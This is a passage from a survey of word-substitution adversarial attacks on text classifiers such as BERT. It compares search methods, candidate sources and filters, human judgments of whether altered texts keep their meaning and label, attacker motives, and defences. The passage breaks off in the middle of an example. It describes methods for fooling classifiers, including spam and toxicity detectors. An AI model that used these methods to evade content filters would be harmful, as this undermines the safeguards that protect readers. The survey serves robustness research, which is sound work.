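In the unfiltered results, nearly every method fools BERT, but greedy search changes 9.2% of the words while continued sampling changes 37.5%. In a 20-word review, that is about two words compared with seven or eight. The success rate does not measure this benefit of search. Under the 25% cap that many studies set, many of the successes from continued sampling would presumably become failures, and the choice of search would affect the success rate again.

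### Query limits and text length

The comparisons so far did not limit the number of queries. Yoo and colleagues also measured success under query limits of up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches led when the limit was low. Greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose, while the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm lagged behind. On SNLI, whose sentences are very short, the queries used for ranking brought no net benefit.

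At the lowest query limits, visiting the words in random order beat ranking them by deletion, because random order starts substituting immediately. At all higher limits, ranking did better despite the extra queries it uses. Order also mattered when queries were unlimited, especially in long texts. On Yelp with HowNet candidates, random order succeeded on 72.3% of texts and ranking by deletion on 91.9%. Both methods can eventually try every word, so the gap probably arises because the BERTScore filter limits the total amount of change. A search that starts with unimportant words can reach that limit before it gets to the important ones.

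Thorough searches need many more queries on longer texts, as the formulas for query counts predict. With BERT as the victim and HowNet candidates, greedy search on MR used 3.6 times as many queries as ranking by deletion, and its success rate was 25 percentage points higher. On Yelp it used ten times as many queries, 3,668 against 364, and gained only 1.3 points. The particle swarm gained another 3.4 points there but used 62,346 queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and ranked search for anything longer than a few sentences. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or the particle swarm.

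In *PARSE*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) looked for a compromise for long texts. They argue that ranked searches fail because the rankings are unstable. They removed the least important word from each text, ranked the rest again and counted how many words changed position. Averaged over three victim models, 45.5% of the words moved on MR and 72.4% on Yelp. Most swapped places with words of similar importance, so the ranking was only roughly right.

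Their search method, PARSE, therefore groups consecutive words in the ranking if all of them moved, and chooses their substitutes together. It takes the groups in order of importance and keeps a beam of the best texts. The table shows its results against a convolutional network on 500 Yelp reviews, using HowNet candidates.

| Search method | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.0% | 252 |
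| Ranked by deletion | 91.6% | 234 |
| PARSE, b = 1 | 93.2% | 378 |
| PARSE, b = 8 | 96.8% | 1,065 |
| Greedy | 96.4% | 3,327 |
| Genetic | 97.1% | 13,469 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 97.8% | 18,327 |
| Particle swarm | 98.5% | 51,341 |

PARSE with a beam of width 8 matched greedy search with about a third of the queries. The published formula picks the best of all combinations of substitutes within a group, but the groups averaged more than nine words on Yelp, and nine words with ten substitutes each have a billion combinations. The program presumably takes a shortcut that the formula omits, such as choosing the substitutes one at a time.

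The table also shows that success rates can differ little between search methods on long reviews. The particle swarm's success rate is 6.9 percentage points higher than that of ranking by deletion, but it uses about 220 times as many queries.

### Changing the candidates and filters

Other experiments keep the search fixed and vary the search space. Morris and colleagues removed one filter at a time from TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search. The table gives the success rates against BERT.

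| Filter removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Grammar checker | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Sentence-encoder threshold | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Word-vector threshold | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

The word-vector threshold had by far the largest effect, and the grammar checker had almost none. Each row shows the result of removing only one filter, so the remaining filters may hide part of the removed filter's effect. For example, the strict word-vector threshold may already exclude most of the texts that the grammar checker would reject.

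Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on the genetic attack's candidate lists. They raised the number of neighbours from eight to 20, the distance limit from 0.5 to 1, and the number of candidates the language model keeps from four to ten. With the same genetic search, the success rate rose by 6.0 to 22.6 percentage points in all six combinations of victim model and dataset. Against BERT on SST-2 it rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, although fewer of the successful attacks were valid.

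Zhan and colleagues ran the most extensive experiments of this kind in their 2024 study. They attacked BERT on AG News, MR and SST-2, using only two searches, greedy and ranked greedy. They varied the source of candidates, the number of candidates per word, and each filter, and ran 1,000 attacks for every setting.

On AG News with the ranked search, raising the candidate limit from 10 to 50 increased the success rate by 19% and the number of queries by 121%. It also reduced the number of changed words by 15%, because the search more often found a substitute that had a large effect on the classifier's output. The higher limit made little difference with WordNet and HowNet, which rarely have that many substitutes. Masked language models and counter-fitted embeddings led to higher success rates than these two databases but needed more queries.

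Every filter tested lowered the success rate. The sentence encoder lowered it more than BERTScore did at the same thresholds. This doesn't show that the encoder measures meaning better, because a threshold of 0.9 is less strict for BERTScore, which stays high whenever most words are unchanged.

### Which phase matters more

Zhan and colleagues argue that the search space has a much greater effect than the search method. They proposed two standard search spaces for comparing attacks. SSIP is designed to produce changes that readers won't notice. It takes up to 20 candidates per word from HowNet, requires a BERTScore of at least 0.95 and doesn't replace stop words. SSET is designed to achieve a high success rate. It takes 20 candidates from a masked RoBERTa model and applies no filters.

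They then ran eight published attacks in each space without changing how the attacks search. The table shows the success rates against BERT. Faster-GA and Improved-GA are later variants of Alzantot's genetic attack, and TextBugger misspells words as well as replacing them.

| Attack | AG News: SSIP | AG News: own space | AG News: SSET | MR: SSIP | MR: own space | MR: SSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
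| BAE | 9.7% | 17.9% | 81.6% | 29.8% | 61.3% | 96.6% |
| TextFooler | 8.3% | 50.6% | 85.2% | 28.7% | 71.8% | 96.4% |
| TextBugger | 10.8% | 54.4% | 87.3% | 27.6% | 58.7% | 98.4% |
| PWWS | 20.8% | 46.5% | 82.1% | 42.1% | 80.2% | 98.8% |
| Particle swarm | 25.6% | 56.8% | 94.0% | 47.5% | 90.1% | 100.0% |
| Genetic | 14.8% | 26.0% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 52.4% | 74.9% |
| Faster-GA | 20.9% | 16.5% | 41.8% | 51.9% | 43.1% | 92.6% |
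| Improved-GA | 21.1% | 33.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% | 78.3% | 95.9% |

The comparison between BAE and TextFooler gives the clearest evidence that the search space matters. Both attacks rank words by the effect of deleting them and then replace them greedily, so they differ mainly in their search spaces, meaning the candidates they generate and the filters they apply. On AG News, TextFooler succeeded on 50.6% of texts and BAE on 17.9% when each used its own search space. When they shared a search space, their success rates never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points, so almost all of TextFooler's lead came from its search space.

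Taken at face value, the rest of the table shows that the search method mattered as much as the search space. Moving an attack from SSIP to SSET raised its success rate by an average of 54 percentage points. But within SSET on AG News, success rates ranged from 37.2% to 94.0%, a gap of 57 points, even though the searches supposedly had the same texts available.

The attacks may not have had quite the same texts to choose from, however. The three genetic attacks did worst in SSET on AG News, and they changed only about 12% of the words, while the others changed between 16% and 43%. Alzantot's original attack had a cap of 20%. If Zhan and colleagues treated that cap as part of the search and kept it, the genetic attacks had fewer texts to choose from. TextBugger added about three grammar errors per AG News text in SSET, while the other attacks added almost none, which suggests that it was still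 misspelling words. Without these four attacks, the range in SSET falls to 12 points on AG News and 4 on MR, but in SSIP it is still 17 and 19 points.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on the search space. The genetic attack beat TextFooler in SSIP on both datasets, as it did in Morris and colleagues' experiment, but lost in SSET by 48 points on AG News. Testing two search methods in a single space therefore can't show which is better.

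Improved-GA modifies both phases of the original genetic attack by letting the search change the same position repeatedly and raising the number of candidates from 8 to 50. With the candidates equalised, it beat the original by 6 points in SSIP and 13 in SSET on AG News, so at least part of its improvement came from the search.

Zang and colleagues tested every combination of three candidate sources and three search methods, and in their results the search contributed more to attack success. The table shows the success rates against BERT on SST-2.

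| Source of candidates | Greedy | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with language model | 56.2% | 66.2% | – |
| WordNet | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| HowNet | 74.8% | – | 91.2% |

The two blank cells are for attacks that have identical success rates in the paper. Their modification rates differ (11.6% and 8.3%), so one row must contain a copying error. It is probably the row for HowNet with the genetic algorithm, because the printed figure of 74.4% would put HowNet behind WordNet here, while Zang and colleagues write that HowNet consistently beat the other sources.

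The four cells that pair greedy or swarm search with WordNet or HowNet avoid this problem and allow a direct comparison of the two phases. The next table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets.

| Victim | From greedy to swarm search | From WordNet to HowNet |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| BERT | 16.1 | 10.1 |

Averaged over both victims, the search added about 11 points and the source about 10. Against BERT, the search mattered more.

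Several features of the experiment favour the swarm search. The greedy method comes from PWWS and ignores earlier changes when it chooses substitutes, and Zang and colleagues did not limit the swarm's queries. They also discarded altered texts with more than 25% of their words changed, which penalises a search that makes unnecessary changes. But search can improve on a better baseline too. In 26 comparisons by Liu and colleagues, local search beat TextFooler's ranked search by 5 to 14 points with the same candidates and filters.

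The results disagree largely because the experiments change the search space by different amounts. Zang and colleagues replaced one dictionary-like source with another. Yoo and colleagues compared a space with less than one neighbour per word to a much larger one, and Zhan and colleagues compared a strict filter with none. An experimenter can make the effect of the space almost as large as they like by removing filters until nearly every attack succeeds, but no search can raise the success rate above c.

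Removing a filter from the search space can raise the success rate by admitting texts that fool the victim only because their correct label has changed. A better search of a fixed space raises the success rate without loosening the attack's definition of an acceptable change, because it searches the same set of texts. A fair comparison would therefore use spaces with equal shares of valid altered texts and measure how much each phase adds. None of these experiments does this for every combination of space and search.

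### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent controlled comparisons mostly vary one phase. In 2025, Belde and colleagues compared selection methods while keeping the candidates fixed. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, with no limit on changed words, the choice of method changed the number of queries but hardly affected the success rate. In 2026, Chen and colleagues kept the selection method fixed and compared candidates from RL-ATTACK's model before and after training. The trained model's candidates made the attack slightly more successful. Both experiments started close to the maximum success rate, so neither could have found a large gain.

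Other recent papers still compare whole attacks. Singh and colleagues compared GAversary, their 2026 genetic attack, with BAE and A2T. They report the following results for attacks on a convolutional network.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | – |
| A2T | 44.3% | 16 |
| BAE | 27.6% | 59 |
| GAversary | 5.8% | 92 |

The GAversary paper credits its gain over BAE and A2T to the genetic algorithm's ability to explore. But GAversary takes its candidates from ordinary GloVe vectors, while BAE and A2T apply strict similarity filters. It changed 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words as the other two attacks, as looser limits would allow. The comparison therefore can't show whether the search or the candidates produced the gain. Running GAversary's search with BAE's candidates and filters would separate the two effects, as Morris and colleagues did for TextFooler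 and the genetic attack in 2020.

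## The quality of the altered text

An attack counts as a success whenever it changes the victim model's prediction, even if it has turned a positive review into a negative one or into nonsense. Judging the altered text requires assessing four properties separately: its correct label, meaning, grammar and naturalness.

Morris and colleagues use Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to illustrate three problems with altered text. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" changes the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect tampering. A substitution can also keep the meaning but change the correct label. Swapping "why" for "wherefore" does this if the classifier separates Modern from Early Modern English.

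| Property | How people judge it | How programs estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Classify the altered text | No direct measure; similarity scores stand in for one |
| Meaning | Compare both texts and rate whether the meaning survived | Word vectors, sentence encoders, BERTScore |
| Grammar | Say whether the changes introduced errors | A grammar checker such as LanguageTool |
| Naturalness | Guess whether the text is real or computer-altered | Perplexity, or a classifier trained to spot altered text |

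Attacks use the programs because human checks are slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out.

### Human ratings of TextFooler and the genetic attack

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings of each through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Judges saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set the threshold for preserved meaning at 4 (agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot's genetic attack 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer.

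The gap between the two attacks probably comes from their filters. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches with the same strict filters, the ratings were 4.06 for TextFooler's search and 4.11 for the genetic search.

Jin and colleagues, who created TextFooler, had reported a much better result. They asked judges whether each altered text was similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average on MR was 0.91. The MR rating from Morris and colleagues, 3.37 out of 5, is only 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two studies attacked different models, but the wording of the question probably matters more, because two sentences that share most of their words look "similar" even if one changed word reverses the meaning.

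LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people seldom make, such as "a" or "an" before a plural, which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 altered texts.

To test naturalness, Morris and colleagues showed judges a shuffled mix of real MR sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler. The judges classified 69.2% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They flagged 57.0% of the altered texts as computer-altered, but also 18.6% of the real ones.

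### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that would satisfy their judges. People rated pairs of words, and on average they agreed that meaning was preserved when the cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings was at least about 0.9. With that limit in place, the researchers generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds and had people rate 100 texts from each. On average, the judges agreed that the texts kept their meaning at a threshold of 0.98. This threshold applies to a BERT-based encoder trained to measure similarity, so it isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's limit for the Universal Sentence Encoder.

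TFAdjusted combines these two thresholds with LanguageTool and keeps TextFooler's search. The table compares the two attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning: TextFooler | Meaning: TFAdjusted | Success: TextFooler | Success: TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
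| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The altered texts also became harder to spot. Judges' accuracy at telling them from real MR sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%.

Ten randomly chosen attempts on MR illustrate what the new filters removed. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. In that one, TFAdjusted changed "clever bits" to "clever traits", while TextFooler changed it to "clever smithereens". TextFooler's other successes included changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough". In both cases the victim's new label is arguably correct.

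The word threshold accounts for most of the fall in attack success. On Yelp, removing it closes 79% of the gap to TextFooler, while removing the sentence threshold closes 20% and removing the grammar checker less than 1%. On IMDB, the version without a word threshold beat TextFooler, presumably because TextFooler still has a loose one. Morris and colleagues did not collect human ratings for these versions, so the ablation shows which filter blocks attacks but not which one improves the text.

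LanguageTool finds no new errors in TFAdjusted's texts, but only because the attack has already discarded every text in which LanguageTool found one.

### How often readers keep the original label

To test whether altered texts keep their original label, Zang and colleagues took 200 altered SST-2 texts that had fooled the victim, for each combination of attack and victim. They asked three people to label each text positive or negative and used the majority vote. Between 65.5% and 74.5% of the altered texts kept their original label, compared with 90.0% of unaltered texts.

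With only two labels, these percentages need care, because readers who guessed would still match the original label half the time. Suppose that a share k of altered texts really keeps its label, and that the vote goes wrong on 10% of texts whatever the attack has done. The measured validity is then

0.9 × k + 0.1 × (1 − k),

and the results imply that k lies between 69% and 81%. But if the attack leaves the other texts too muddled to classify, so that readers guess, the second term becomes 0.5 × (1 − k) and k falls to between 39% and 61%.

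Zang and colleagues found no significant difference in validity between their attack and the two they compared it with. With 200 texts per attack, a gap of less than about eight percentage points would not be significant in their test, so moderate differences could exist. Texts altered by each of the three attacks scored significantly lower on validity than the originals. Annotators also rated naturalness from 1 to 3. The averages were 2.17 to 2.21 for the attacks and 2.30 for the originals, and none of these differences was significant.

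*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a much larger study, found clearer differences between attacks. Its 378 participants judged the output of nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. They gave the original label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones. For TextFooler and two variants of Alzantot's attack, which all draw on counter-fitted embeddings, the figure was 84% to 88%, not significantly below that for unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, which take candidates from masked language models, it was only 55.4%, close to chance. This fits the tendency of masked language models to propose antonyms.

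Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the real ones. When told how many words had changed, they identified 52.4% of the changed words. These figures may overstate what an unsuspecting reader would notice, because the questionnaire explained computer alteration in advance and asked about it for every text. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled modification rates evenly up to 40%, so heavily altered texts may be more common in the study than in an attack's normal output.

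The grammar results reported by Dyrmishi and colleagues may be reversed. Participants said that 40.6% of altered texts contained errors absent from the original, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. That supports the view that grammar checkers miss much of what people notice. But Dyrmishi and colleagues also report two odd findings: people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw errors (44.6%) than of texts in which they saw none (73.0%), and they saw fewer errors in heavily altered texts. Participants were asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that it has no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the results are reversed, which would explain both findings.

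### People as attackers

The algorithms may do badly because the task is hard for anyone. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 people attack RoBERTa on 170 IMDB reviews. The participants could replace single words but not add or delete any. They saw RoBERTa's score after each attempt and which words most affected it. Other people then rated the altered reviews and texts from four algorithms.

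| Attacker | Success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | All texts with more grammar errors than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 56.5% |
| Genetic, faster variant | 38.2% | 86% | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 92.4% |
| HowNet with particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 22.4% |

People fooled the classifier about half the time, and 42% of their successes no longer had the original sentiment. Their texts were no more natural than most of the algorithms' texts. But people needed far fewer queries, an average of 10.9 for successes that kept the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler. The 10.9 excludes the queries used to produce the word display.

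The algorithms scored high for sentiment partly because IMDB reviews are long and give readers plenty of other clues. In one review, TextFooler replaced "dullest" in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" with "neatest", which means nearly the opposite, and raters still gave the review the most negative score possible. Mozes and colleagues also excluded texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, so a review that an attack had made ambiguous might not count against the attack.

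### Judging one swap at a time

When people rate a whole text, the many unchanged words can hide bad swaps. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, therefore showed people an 11-word window around each swap. People rated how far they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. For 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, the average ratings were 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of BAE's scored above 5, which stands for "somewhat agree".

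Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete attacks were valid, meaning in their case that every swap preserved the meaning. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the estimate is

p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

If each word substitution has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance. By this calculation, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, below 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. The paper therefore concludes that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

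The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but argue that the estimate is still too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. The estimate could also be too low, because some texts contain more words with close synonyms than others, so good swaps may cluster. In the extreme case, if every attack changed the same number of words and its swaps were all good or all bad, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid instead of 4%. Ratings of complete texts would show how many attacks are valid, but the study did not collect them.

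Even 24% would be far below the share of texts that keep their label. The next table lists the estimates alongside the results of the three studies of sentiment labels. The IMDB and mixed-review columns report results for the faster variant of the genetic attack.

| Attack | Label kept: SST-2, BERT | Label kept: IMDB, RoBERTa | Label kept: mixed short reviews, DistilBERT | Every swap keeps the meaning: estimate |
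|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | – | 93% | 85.9% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 66.5% | – | 74.8% | Just under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | – | – | 71.1% | Below 2% |
| BAE | – | 82% | 55.4% | About 1% |
| Genetic | 74.5% | 86% | 84.2% | – |
| HowNet with particle swarm | 72.0% | 82% | 63.5% | – |

These results are compatible, because a clumsy or inaccurate swap often leaves a review as positive or negative as before, but they lead to very different conclusions about the victim. TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of MR texts. If about 86% of those successes keep their correct label, TextFooler causes a real misclassification for roughly three quarters of the sentences it attacks. If only 4% of the successes preserve the meaning, it causes a misclassification with the meaning intact for about 3% of them.

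### How search affects quality

The studies above compare whole attacks, which differ in their candidates, filters and searches. Yoo and colleagues measured the effect of search alone, using the fixed search spaces described in the previous section. They compared the searches only on texts where all of them had succeeded, so that a search could not look better by failing on the hard texts. The table gives results for BERT with embedding candidates.

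| Search method | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: sentence similarity | Yelp: rise in perplexity | SNLI: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, b = 8 | 3.20% | 0.950 | 20.1% | 5.59% |
| Greedy | 3.41% | 0.948 | 21.5% | 5.59% |
| Ranked by PWWS's score | 4.36% | 0.942 | 27.3% | 5.63% |
| Genetic | 5.06% | 0.936 | 33.9% | 5.71% |
| Ranked by "unknown" token | 6.48% | 0.930 | 43.5% | 6.56% |
| Particle swarm | 6.61% | 0.929 | 47.3% | 5.76% |
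| Ranked by deletion | 6.85% | 0.928 | 47.2% | 6.77% |
| Random order | 8.18% | 0.920 | 59.1% | 7.06% |

In a 150-word Yelp review, beam search changes about five words, while search that ranks words using the "unknown" token changes about ten. Ranked search probably makes more weak swaps because it chooses which word to replace before testing substitutes. On SNLI's short sentences, the share of words changed differs by only about one percentage point.

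The particle swarm had the highest success rate in this search space on Yelp but changed about twice as many words as beam search did. An attacker who wants natural text may therefore prefer beam search, even though it fails slightly more often.

Changing fewer words does not necessarily preserve more labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that heavier modification made texts more suspicious and less clear but had no measurable effect on whether readers kept the label. Mozes and colleagues likewise found that texts with more changed words were rated less natural (correlation −0.31). A search that finds ways to change fewer words should therefore mainly help an attacker avoid suspicion. Preserving the label depends more on the candidates and filters, because a single antonym can change it.

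The source of the candidates also affects grammar. In Zang and colleagues' attacks on BERT with SST-2, WordNet candidates raised the number of grammar errors by 4.1% to 4.7%, while HowNet candidates raised it by 2.0% to 2.2%, depending on the search method. HowNet's advantage may come from the step that inflects each substitute to match the original word.

### Are models robust to true synonyms?

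Morris and colleagues conclude from TFAdjusted that classifiers are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues make a stronger claim for robustness. They changed TextFooler's sentence filter so that it always compares the altered text with the original, then raised the thresholds.

| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Compared with | Success: AG News | Success: Yelp |
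|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous text | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original text | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original text | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original text | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Comparing with the original text removed 60 percentage points of success on AG News without any change to the thresholds.

Hauser and colleagues also found that the attacks tend to insert words that BERT seldom saw in training. On AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the training set, while their replacements occurred a median of 18 times. The replacements were also more typical of other labels. The original word had its highest relative frequency under the correct label in 67% of cases, but the replacement did in only 25%. A classifier that learns from word frequencies would likely make errors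 on such texts.

These results show that many reported successes depend on poor substitutes, but not how many good substitutes would work, because strict filters discard valid texts along with invalid ones. Hauser and colleagues make this objection to TFAdjusted's thresholds, since their judges accepted some swaps with lower similarity. The objection also applies to their table. TFAdjusted uses only counter-fitted neighbours, and the word-vector filter tends to favour inflected forms such as "films" over true synonyms. TFAdjusted's success rates of 5% to 15% are therefore closer to a lower limit than to a measure of how well BERT handles synonyms. Even those rates would be enough for an attacker who can choose among many messages.

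Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, also challenge the claim of robustness. Their method first changes a few words of an SST-2 sentence, not necessarily preserving its meaning, and then checks whether one synonym swap in the new sentence flips the prediction. For BERT, they found a sentence that could be flipped this way within six changes of 98.7% of the test sentences, and needed 1.4 changes on average. The genetic attack, applied directly to the test sentences, succeeded on 41%. On a simpler model, for example, they changed "production of grease" to "production of musicals", after which swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" turned a negative prediction positive.

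This shows that synonym errors exist close to almost every test sentence, including sentences that resist ordinary attacks. However, these errors are much easier to find than a successful attack on a given sentence, because the search can move towards sentences near the model's decision boundary, where even a tiny difference between two synonyms can change the prediction. In the constructed sentences that people checked, the swap preserved the sentiment 71% of the time, compared with 85% for the same kind of swap in the original sentences. The result is evidence against the idea that BERT treats synonyms alike, but it gives little indication of how often an attacker could alter a particular text to evade the classifier.

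### Do attackers need imperceptible changes?

Adversarial images often look identical to the originals. Text has no exact equivalent, and *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks meant to preserve the text's appearance, for instance by altering a few characters, from attacks meant to preserve its meaning. Word substitution is of the second kind. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argued that obvious errors make an attack impractical against real systems because people and grammar checkers can catch them.

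In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022; not the OASIS or RL-ATTACK teams) dispute the requirement that altered text stay close to the original in security research. A spammer wants a message to get past the filter and still work on its reader, and has no reason to keep it close to an earlier draft. The paper proposes testing attacks on tasks where someone has a motive to cheat, and introduces Advbench, a collection of datasets for such tests.

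Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that spam, phishing and fake news also target people. A phishing email in strange English may reach the inbox but fail to deceive the reader, and hate speech that no longer reads as hateful doesn't serve its purpose. In their view, invalid or unnatural text poses no relevant threat.

The reply is convincing about labels but less so about naturalness. Spam has to remain spam whatever the attacker's goals, so Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't justify swaps that change the correct label. How natural the text must be depends on the reader. An awkwardly worded insult can still hurt its target, but a fake bank notice has to look genuine. Morris and colleagues mention people who download an illegally copied document, know that someone has altered it to evade detection, and don't mind as long as they can read it.

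Attackers who do not need to stay close to an original text have less need for word substitution, because they can misspell words, add harmless text or rewrite the message completely. A classifier's resistance to synonym swaps is then weak evidence of how secure it is. A high attack success rate on film reviews is also weak evidence, since few people have a reason to disguise a film review.

Studies that attack security classifiers do not necessarily measure text quality better. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses Advbench to attack detectors of disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information. It scores the altered texts by sentence-encoder similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors, none of which measures whether altered spam still works as spam. A direct test would be to show the messages to people who do not expect tampering and record how many respond.

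## Defences and results on large language models

Adversarial training defends against word substitution by adding altered texts to the training data. Its protection depends on the search that found those texts, and another search may find texts that still fool the model. A certified defence fixes the sets of candidate words in advance and proves, for a given text, that no combination of those candidates changes the prediction. The proof holds however the attacker searches those sets, but an attack that uses other words can still succeed.

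### Training on altered texts

Zang and colleagues attacked an LSTM on the training texts of SST-2, added 692 of the altered texts to the training set (10% of its size) and retrained the model. They repeated this with texts from three attacks. They also hand-picked 692 texts from their own attack whose original label was still correct. The table shows how much each set of texts raised or lowered the success rate of later attacks, in percentage points.

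| Later attack | Success before | Genetic attack's texts | WordNet greedy texts | HowNet swarm texts | HowNet swarm, hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 67.7% | −2.60 | −0.60 | −3.53 | −5.10 |
| WordNet, greedy | 73.3% | −2.67 | −3.50 | −3.13 | −3.53 |
| HowNet, swarm | 93.8% | −1.07 | +0.03 | −2.93 | −4.33 |

Training on the hand-picked texts lowered the attack success rate by 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.2 for unselected texts from the same attack. This makes sense, because an altered review that has changed from positive to negative enters the training set with the wrong label. But all the effects are small. The swarm attack still succeeded on 89.5% of texts after training on the hand-picked ones. With 1,000 attacked texts, sampling error is about 1.5 points for a success rate near 70%, so some of the differences between columns may be chance.

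Morris and colleagues added far more altered texts to the training data and found even less benefit. They attacked BERT on the 9,595 training texts of MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts, and TFAdjusted, which has stricter filters, produced 825. They added each set to the original data, trained BERT for ten passes and attacked it again on 1,000 test texts, averaging the results over five random seeds. Neither set changed robustness significantly. TextFooler's texts also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Alzantot and colleagues had also found that adversarial training did not improve robustness, but Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement.

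One likely reason for the weak results is that each training text gains at most one altered version out of what may be billions. The model can learn to classify that version correctly and still misclassify many others, and the next attack searches for errors in the retrained model.

### Why training needs a cheap search

A defender can instead generate new altered texts throughout training, against the current version of the model. Whether this is practical depends on how many queries the search needs. At the query counts that Morris and colleagues measured with TextFooler's filters, attacking all 9,595 training texts in each of ten passes would take about 7.4 million queries with ranked greedy search and 310 million with the genetic search. The real numbers would probably rise during training, because more searches would fail as the model became harder to attack, and a ranked search that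 fails has to try every word.

Unlike a black-box attacker, the defender has access to the model's gradients. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, describe defences that use these gradients to generate altered texts faster. Other defences train on the whole region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms. Bouri and colleagues note that adversarial training is still much slower than ordinary training and gives no guarantee.

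*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) compared mixtures of training texts for Bangla sentiment classifiers. It trained five models on four datasets, adding paraphrases, back-translations (texts translated into English and back) or altered texts from all its attack types. The table gives average attack success rates against the resulting models.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all types |
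|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

The full mixture did best, but only by a few points. Ahmed and colleagues say the training recovers robustness, but they do not report how often the same attacks succeed against undefended versions of these models, so the size of any recovery is unknown. They used one random seed and did not ask people whether the altered texts kept their labels. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of training texts. Averaged over the three kinds of training, BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL, which was pretrained on several Indian languages, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT, which was pretrained mainly on Bangla.

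### Interval bounds

In 2019, Jia and colleagues introduced a certified defence against word substitution that uses interval bound propagation. It replaces each word's vector with a box containing the vectors of all its candidates, then calculates lower and upper bounds on the network's output for any inputs inside the boxes.

Take the two-word text "clever film", with the candidates "smart" and "crafty" for "clever", and "movie" for "film". Suppose that each word has a vector of two numbers:

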